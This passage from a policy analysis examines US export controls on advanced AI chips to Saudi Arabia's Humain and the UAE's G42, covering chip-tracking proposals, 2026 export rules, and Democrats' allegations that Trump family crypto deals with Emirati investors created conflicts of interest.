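3. Keep computing capacity under US control. No US hyperscaler (a company with giant cloud data centres, such as Amazon) would have more than 49% of its advanced capacity overseas. No single country without a US defence treaty would host more than 10% of the world's computing power for training frontier models. The goal for advanced US computing power in Chinese hands would be 0%.
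4. Set limits in computing power instead of numbers of chips.
5. Ban Chinese chips and equipment from advanced data centres that use US technology, and bar Chinese entities and nationals from physical or remote access.
6. Enforce strict cyber, physical and personnel security, with tamper-evident cameras.
7. Train all frontier models in the United States and keep their weights under US control, physically and legally.
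8. Make partners choose sides, by refusing Chinese military bases, adopting export controls equivalent to American ones and screening investments. Emirati funds, including Lunate, would have to stay out of Chinese AI and semiconductors.

The percentages would hardly constrain Humain. The 49% limit covers US hyperscalers, so it would apply to Amazon's Saudi zone but not to Humain's own chips. Humain is also far from the 10% limit, since 35,000 GB300s need only about 84 megawatts with cooling, and the first phase of the Emirati campus alone would have 1,000 megawatts. It is hard to hold Saudi Arabia to the 0% goal while the United States licenses sales to Alibaba and Tencent.

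In September 2025, while the US and Saudi governments were still negotiating over the chips, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, which addressed Saudi Arabia directly. The paper favoured a "secure, phased, and verifiable deal" and argued that Washington could be demanding because "Saudi Arabia needs American AI more than America needs Saudi capital".

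The think tank wanted the deal to go ahead only if every Saudi recipient met eight conditions. Data centres would need the highest physical and cyber security, background checks and insider-threat training for staff, identity checks on customers, and regular audits of where the chips were and how they were used. American companies would have to deploy, maintain and oversee most of the AI chips in Saudi data centres, and someone would have to verify that the chips were not used for repression. Recipients would also have to end partnerships with Chinese firms in strategic technologies such as AI, and Chinese vendors would have to leave core digital infrastructure and services related to US security and intelligence cooperation.

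CNAS itself expected Saudi Arabia to resist pressure to align fully with American technology, so the condition on Chinese partnerships was the most likely to fail. Humain has since commissioned a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

### How Humain measures up

This is how Humain's known terms compare with the main demands on the two lists:

| Demand | Status, December 2026 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
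| Limit set in computing power | Met | The approval counts GB300-equivalents |
| No Chinese access to the chips | Partly met | Humain may not host training of Chinese frontier models; other uses are unclear |
| No Chinese equipment in data centres | Partly met | Humain reportedly pledged not to buy from Huawei; its position on other Chinese suppliers is unclear |
| No partnerships with Chinese AI firms | Unmet | The MiniMax commission |
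| Frontier training and weights kept in the US | Unmet | No US rule requires it |
| Strict site and staff security | Unknown | The licence terms are secret |
| Audits of chip locations and uses | Unknown | Humain must report to BIS, but on what is secret |
| American oversight of most chips | Unknown | No public commitment |
| Checks against use for repression | Unknown | No public commitment |

The promise about frontier models is narrower than either list. It covers only training, so Humain can run finished Chinese open-source models for its customers without breaking it. Further training is harder to classify. If a Saudi ministry trained a Chinese open model on Arabic documents in Humain's data centre, American chips would have improved a Chinese model without any Chinese company using the servers. A Chinese developer might also argue that a model a year behind the best is not a "frontier"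 one.

Humain's reported pledge not to use Huawei equipment is easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whose equipment is in the building. But the pledge binds only Humain, and much of the Saudi telephone network still uses Huawei equipment.

### Chips or computing power?

By November 2025, Humain planned to acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. The Commerce Department has approved 35,000, about 6% of that. The small share is itself a safeguard, because the department can watch how Humain behaves before licensing more. This is the phased approach CNAS wanted.

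The computing power of the other 94% depends on which chips Humain buys. Nvidia advertised its next system, Vera Rubin, as having 3.3 times the peak speed of a GB300 system with the same number of processors, though the gain in practice depends on the task. At peak speed, 600,000 of the newer processors would equal about 2 million GB300s, and the 35,000 would be less than 2% of the plan's computing power.

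Moolenaar raised the problem that the reported Emirati cap of 500,000 chips a year would allow more computing power as chips improved. If one Vera Rubin chip is equivalent to 3.3 GB300s, the cap would allow the equivalent of 1.65 million GB300s a year once buyers switched to Vera Rubin, without being renegotiated.

The November 2025 approvals largely avoid the problem. An allowance of 35,000 GB300-equivalents covers only about 10,600 Vera Rubin processors. The Commerce Department did not explain how it calculates equivalence, and comparing memory instead of speed would give a different number. Still, the administration did what Moolenaar had asked on this point.

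### What a location check can detect

The most automatic form of location verification is a timed "ping". A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The server measures the delay, which sets a maximum distance because no signal travels faster than light. If the server were in Riyadh and the chip in Beijing, some 6,600 kilometres away, the reply would arrive at least 44 milliseconds after the number was sent. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

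A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion also causes delay. An unplugged chip sends no reply at all, and a thief who extracts a chip's secret key could make another device reply in its place. In these cases, someone has to check in person where the chip is.

Pings also can't identify who is using a chip, so a GB300 in Riyadh would pass the check even if a Chinese laboratory were renting it over the network. At Humain's few large sites, location verification would mostly help detect smuggling, which is already the risk that ordinary inspectors can catch most easily.

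### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers advanced chips sent to any foreign country, so it would apply to both Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and could choose pings, periodic on-site audits or another method. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, makes a good practical objection to the audits: an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating things first.

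Accounts differ on whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

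In late 2026 negotiators were considering adding the act and other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Days later Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, was still urging the Senate to pass them (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). Even if Congress acts in December 2026, the Commerce Department could wait until late 2027 to impose the requirement, and by then Humain may have received its first 35,000 chips.

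The other bills would affect the Gulf less. Banks is promoting his own SI Overwatch bill, named after the administration's term "super intelligence". A House counterpart would let Congress review chip sales to China and other adversaries. The GAIN AI Act, which Banks and Warren sponsored in 2025, would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern, chiefly China. It addressed the Democrats' complaint that exports make American companies wait longer for chips, but Congress left it out of the defence bill it passed in December 2025.

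### The UAE pulls ahead

At a hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described a security trial of G42. Five months later, the administration stopped requiring licences for chips going to the company.

The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention that trial. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade controls and the American export control officer stationed there. Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS also said it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investor. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status, but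 the rule does not explain how an Abu Dhabi group would become a US company.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* cautions that press reports of licence-free exports overstate the change, because BIS must approve recipients by name. This is a fair correction for the UAE as a whole, but it matters less for G42, the company that worried Congress most, because BIS has already approved it. The rule also does not cap the number of chips or the computing power G42 can buy, so the limit that Moolenaar wanted expressed properly no longer exists.

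A former Commerce official said the new system leaves no room for debate within the administration, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Previously, each licence gave officials a chance to refuse a sale or add a condition. Warren objected the same day, partly over the Trump family's business ties.

Saudi Arabia stayed outside the favoured group, as Freifeld noted. It remains in Country Group D:4, a category for countries that raise missile-technology concerns, and sellers still need a licence to send advanced chips there. The UAE left that category in July. Saudi Arabia is thus under tighter control than the UAE, although Moolenaar's letter named the UAE and not Saudi Arabia.

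### What the November 2026 rule means for Saudi buyers

The rule on remote access kept that licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule restores the requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds five countries with a high risk of diversion. In those five, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The exemption does not extend to Saudi Arabia, so xAI can receive chips without a licence in Malaysia or the UAE but not in Riyadh.

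The larger change for Humain is the limit on Chinese customers. A data centre needs a licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, an H100 has about 15,800 units and a GB300 about 60,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. Two hundred GB300s are about 0.6% of Humain's allowance and far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

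This requirement goes beyond Humain's known promise in one respect. Above the threshold, it covers almost any work for a Chinese company, even if no frontier model is involved, though it exempts commercial recommender systems. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, so it could still grant a licence.

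The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore stay below it by renting a little from each of several unconnected operators.

The limit on Chinese customers also applies to G42. BIS placed the limit in part 744 of the export regulations, and under the July rule, approved Emirati companies must still obey that part. The November rule thus restored one of the checks on G42 that the administration had given up four months earlier.

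### Has Humain received permission for more?

The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced any licence for Humain beyond the original 35,000 GB300-equivalents, but Humain has kept announcing more capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports an 84-megawatt expansion in October 2026, with 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer.

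A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 84 megawatts could power about 43,000 chips, or perhaps 35,000 after cooling. The expansion alone would use Humain's entire allowance, and Humain was already serving customers with AMD's chips in August. Either the department has approved more chips without announcing it, or Humain is planning data centres that it does not yet have permission to fill.

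## Did the Trump family's Gulf business create a conflict of interest?

When the administration stopped requiring licences for chips going to G42 in July 2026, Warren objected partly because of a private sale eighteen months earlier. An investment vehicle tied to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

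Democrats say this money gave the president a conflict of interest, because he stood to profit from people who wanted something from his government. They also say, or strongly hint, that it influenced the decisions on chips. Contracts and payments can establish the conflict, but establishing influence would require evidence of why officials acted as they did.

### What the law requires of a president

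The main federal conflict-of-interest statute makes it a crime for executive-branch officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The president and vice president are exempt, so Trump could legally decide on chips for G42 while his family did business with its chairman. The statute covers Steve Witkoff, the president's special envoy to the Middle East and a co-founder of World Liberty, but it does not automatically treat his adult sons' holdings as his own.

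The bribery statute does not exempt the president. But prosecutors would have to prove that he took money corruptly in return for being influenced in an official act, and the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity would make that even harder.

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause bars federal officeholders from accepting payments or benefits from foreign states or monarchs without the consent of Congress, according to House Judiciary Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Dual Resolutions* (2026). A violation does not require proof of a favour in return. The courts have never settled how broadly the clause applies. In Trump's first term, the Justice Department argued that it did not cover ordinary business at market prices. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group that sued him, reads it as covering any profit, gain or advantage.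 According to CREW's *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses*, two appeals courts ruled in its favour, but the Supreme Court dismissed the cases as moot after he left office.

### The Emirati money

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty with the Witkoffs in September 2024. After the election, Witkoff attended a cryptocurrency conference in the UAE and met Tahnoun. About a week later, two companies named Aryam Investment 1 appeared in Delaware and Abu Dhabi, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 staff report that draws largely on press investigations. Aryam agreed to buy the 49% stake in World Liberty on 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration. The public learned of the sale only a year later, from the Wall Street Journal.

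Fifteen House Democrats wrote in a letter published by House Oversight Democrats (2026) that, of a first instalment of $250 million, about $187 million went to Trump family entities, including one in which the president personally owns a 70% stake, and $31 million went to entities affiliated with Witkoff. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach.

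The date of each payment matters because Trump held no office on 16 January. Money he received that day would probably fall outside the Emoluments Clause, but a second instalment after the inauguration might not. In July 2026 Warren, citing the president's financial disclosure, put his own gain from the deal at $263 million, more than the whole first instalment. If the Trump entities received $187 million from each half of the price and the president's share was 70%, he would have made about $262 million. The close match suggests that the buyers paid the second half on the same terms, probably while he was president, though only the contract and bank records could confirm it.

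It is also unclear whether the buyer counts as a foreign state. Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and belongs to its ruling family, but he may have bought the stake as a private investment.

The next Emirati transaction was public from the start. On 1 May 2025, Zach Witkoff announced that MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed technology investor chaired by Tahnoun, would use World Liberty's token USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Buyers give World Liberty one dollar per token, and World Liberty can invest that money and keep the interest until holders redeem their tokens.

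The value of USD1 in circulation rose from $127 million to over $2.1 billion, so the Emirati investment made up nearly all of it. Senate Banking Democrats quote a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% yield would generate $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. Senators Jeff Merkley and Elizabeth Warren had warned that the deal would probably bring the Trump and Witkoff families "hundreds of millions of dollars". At 4%, interest alone would take two and a half years to reach $200 million, even if the families kept all of it.

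Two weeks after the USD1 announcement, the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and Trump announced the Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi. The Democrats' staff report lists both among ten decisions between March 2025 and February 2026 that it says helped the UAE. The others include a $1.4 billion arms sale, a pardon for Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, and a 15% stake in TikTok for MGX. The list would be stronger evidence if the staff had also looked for decisions that went against the UAE, or for similar favours to countries that had bought nothing from the family.

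The Trump Organization also earns money from Emirati property. CREW's *Trump's administration keeps rewarding his foreign business partners* reports that the Dubai developer DAMAC paid Trump's companies $12.5 million in his first year back in office. CREW connects the payments to the president's support for DAMAC's data centres. But those data centres are in Ohio and Kansas, so they have little bearing on chip exports.

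### The Saudi ties

The family's known Saudi business is mostly in property, golf and investment management. The Trump Organization licenses its name to Dar Global, a subsidiary of the Saudi developer Dar Al Arkan, for projects including a Trump Tower in Jeddah. Dar Al Arkan is publicly listed, which makes it harder to treat the fees as payments from a foreign state. LIV Golf is more closely linked to the chip deals because the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which owns Humain, has financed the league, and LIV has held tournaments at Trump's courses.

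The largest sum went to the president's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. In 2021, months after he left his job as a White House adviser, the PIF committed $2 billion to his new investment firm, Affinity Partners. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the PIF's advisory panel had objected, and that the firm would earn an annual fee of 1.25%, or $25 million. In September 2025, two months before Humain's chip approval, the PIF and Affinity joined a $55 billion agreement to buy the video-game company Electronic Arts.

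The PIF committed money to Affinity four years before Humain existed, so the investment was not a payment for Humain's chips. The investment could still give the family a reason to keep the Saudi government happy, since the PIF decides whether to invest with Kushner again. But Kushner's income is not the president's, and the Emoluments Clause applies to officeholders, not their relatives.

The eight senators who wrote to Lutnick and Rubio in May 2025 alleged that Trump's net worth was growing after "Saudi and Emirati funds bought his family's cryptocurrencies in recent weeks" (Senate Democrats). Their only source for this was a letter that Merkley and Warren had sent to the Office of Government Ethics on 5 May. The letter's full text, which Senator Jeff Merkley's office published in *Merkley, Warren*, discusses MGX, Binance and USD1 but never mentions a Saudi buyer.

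The source therefore supports only the Emirati half of the claim. Warren signed both letters, so she was in a good position to notice this. No public evidence of a Saudi purchase seems to have emerged since. House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) points out that people can buy the president's own "memecoin", $TRUMP, anonymously, so a Saudi purchase could have happened without becoming public.

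### What the president and the companies reply

Trump denied knowing about the Emirati stake. "My sons are handling that — my family is handling it," he told reporters on 2 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). He said he guessed "they get investments from different people".

If Trump really did not know about the stake, it could not have influenced him in May or November 2025. But the USD1 deal was in the news before he flew to Abu Dhabi, so he could easily have known by then that an Emirati state-backed firm was bringing his family business. He knew about the stake by July 2026, when the Commerce Department exempted G42 from licensing, because reporters had asked him about it five months earlier.

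A World Liberty spokesperson said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the transaction, according to Catenaa's *Warren, Kim demand CFIUS probe of UAE crypto deal* (2026). Even if neither man negotiated the sale, both could profit from it. Witkoff's position is especially awkward because he also worked on the chip agreement. Warren and Senator Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called him "a chief architect" of it.

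World Liberty and the White House were still denying any conflict of interest in late November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). A shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, is also suing World Liberty, alleging that Trump and the company profited illegally from more than $2 billion in deals linked to the UAE. World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws, according to Henderson's *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* (2026).

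The Gulf parties have said much less. G42's best-known answer to Congress dates from early 2024 and concerned its ties to China.

### Did the money influence the chip decisions?

The timing of the Emirati payments is weak evidence that they bought the chip decisions. The payments came first, but the Emiratis had wanted American chips for years, so almost any investment they made would have come before some decision on chips. Comparing the UAE with Saudi Arabia is more informative, because nobody has found a Saudi stake in World Liberty.

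| Date | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | End of the Diffusion Rule's planned cap | End of the Diffusion Rule's planned cap |
| May 2025 | Draft allowing 500,000 chips a year | No known equivalent |
| November 2025 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 | 35,000 GB300-equivalents for Humain |
| July 2026 | No licence needed for approved companies | Licence still needed |

The May 2025 draft gives the allegation some support, but it also has an ordinary explanation. G42 was an established company planning a far larger project than Humain, which had launched that month.

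The November approvals are harder to reconcile with the claim that Tahnoun's half-billion-dollar stake bought chips for G42. Humain received the same allowance without buying a stake, and G42 got far less than the leaked draft would have given it. Critics can reply that the PIF had its own ties to the family through Kushner, so the Saudi approval does not show that such ties were irrelevant. They can also argue that equal treatment was itself a favour to G42, given its record with China.

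The US began treating the UAE and Saudi Arabia differently with a rule in July 2026. The Commerce Department attributed the change to the UAE's help in the war against Iran, which fits the timing better than the Emirati stake in World Liberty does. The stake already existed in November 2025, when the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same number of chips. The war began in February 2026.

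In a letter to Lutnick on 5 August 2026, Warren called the timing of the rule "alarming" because it came after the Emirati investment (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But the headline of the Wall Street Journal report she cited for the investment presented the chips as a reward for Emirati support in the Iran war.

The July rule also promised favourable review for licence applications involving MGX, the firm that had used USD1. A wish to thank the UAE as a wartime partner does not explain why BIS singled out that company, but there may be a commercial reason, since MGX is a major investor in AI with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Warren also cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career staff who warned that technology could leak to China. This suggests that the decision was political, but that would also be true if the aim was to reward a wartime partner.

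CNBC's report on the rule, republished as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), notes that the rule's text contains no evidence that World Liberty influenced the decision. This does little to clear the administration, because officials who had acted for a private reason would be unlikely to state it in the Federal Register.

The evidence that Trump had a conflict of interest is much stronger than the evidence that it influenced US decisions on chips. In 2025 he profited from a sale to a foreign security official whose company, G42, was seeking US permission to buy chips. That would be a conflict even if every decision about G42 was right. The case for a conflict involving Saudi Arabia is weaker, because the largest known payment went to a relative's firm while Trump was out of office.

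### What Congress did

Democrats took all of the main steps in Congress on the conflict of interest. As the minority in both chambers, they could ask for documents and testimony but could not issue subpoenas, because Republicans controlled the committees.

Merkley and Warren gave the Office of Government Ethics four days to answer five questions, including whether the State Department's ethics official had vetted Witkoff's role in the Binance deal. In November 2025, the House Judiciary Democrats published a staff report on the Trump family's cryptocurrency business in general. It cited a Reuters finding that the family had made over $800 million from selling crypto assets in the first half of the year.

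House Oversight Democrats wrote in January 2026 that a foreign government had given World Liberty "enormous sums of money" and then gained access to top-end chips. Both reports came out before the Wall Street Journal revealed the 49% stake, which is now the main evidence.

The revelation prompted several requests in February. Ro Khanna, by then the ranking Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked World Liberty for documents. The Block's headline, *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal*, overstated this, because Khanna could not open an investigation on behalf of the House. Warren and Senator Andy Kim asked the Treasury whether the government's foreign-investment committee had reviewed the sale. Gregory Meeks and 40 House colleagues also asked the Treasury to investigate, according to his office's *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family's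 $500 Million Deal* (2026).

The fifteen House Democrats who described the payments took a more promising approach. They asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, who can demand documents without the majority's permission, to find out whether the stake had influenced the chip licences and whether the White House or the department had made the decision. But they also wrote that Trump had approved the export of 500,000 chips in May 2025, when that was the annual figure in an agreement that was still a draft.

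In April, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, introduced a resolution calling on Trump and Witkoff to give up the business interests and hand any payments from foreign governments to the Treasury. On 23 June, the senior Democrats on four Senate committees and an investigations subcommittee asked the Republican chairmen to hold hearings, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

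Warren demanded on 10 July that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify about what she called a "corrupt deal". In Senate Banking Democrats' *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she also said that Congress should not pass any cryptocurrency law that let the president's family keep profiting. Kessler was already due before a House committee the following week. When Representative Bill Keating asked him there whether he had discussed the Emirati chip controls with Witkoff, Kessler declined to comment.

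In her August letter, Warren asked Lutnick seven questions about the security analysis behind the July rule and the UAE's history as a transit point for restricted goods. None were about World Liberty or Witkoff. Two weeks later, Meeks and Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick directly about financial conflicts, according to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), from Kamlager-Dove's office.

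Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committees can then subpoena World Liberty's contract with Aryam and its payment records, and question Witkoff, Lutnick and Kessler under oath. To test whether money influenced policy, they would need Witkoff's messages about chips from early 2025 and the drafts showing who added MGX to the July rule.

The administration can resist a congressional subpoena by claiming executive privilege, and a 2020 Supreme Court ruling limits subpoenas for a president's personal papers. Congress can hold a witness who defies a subpoena in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute.
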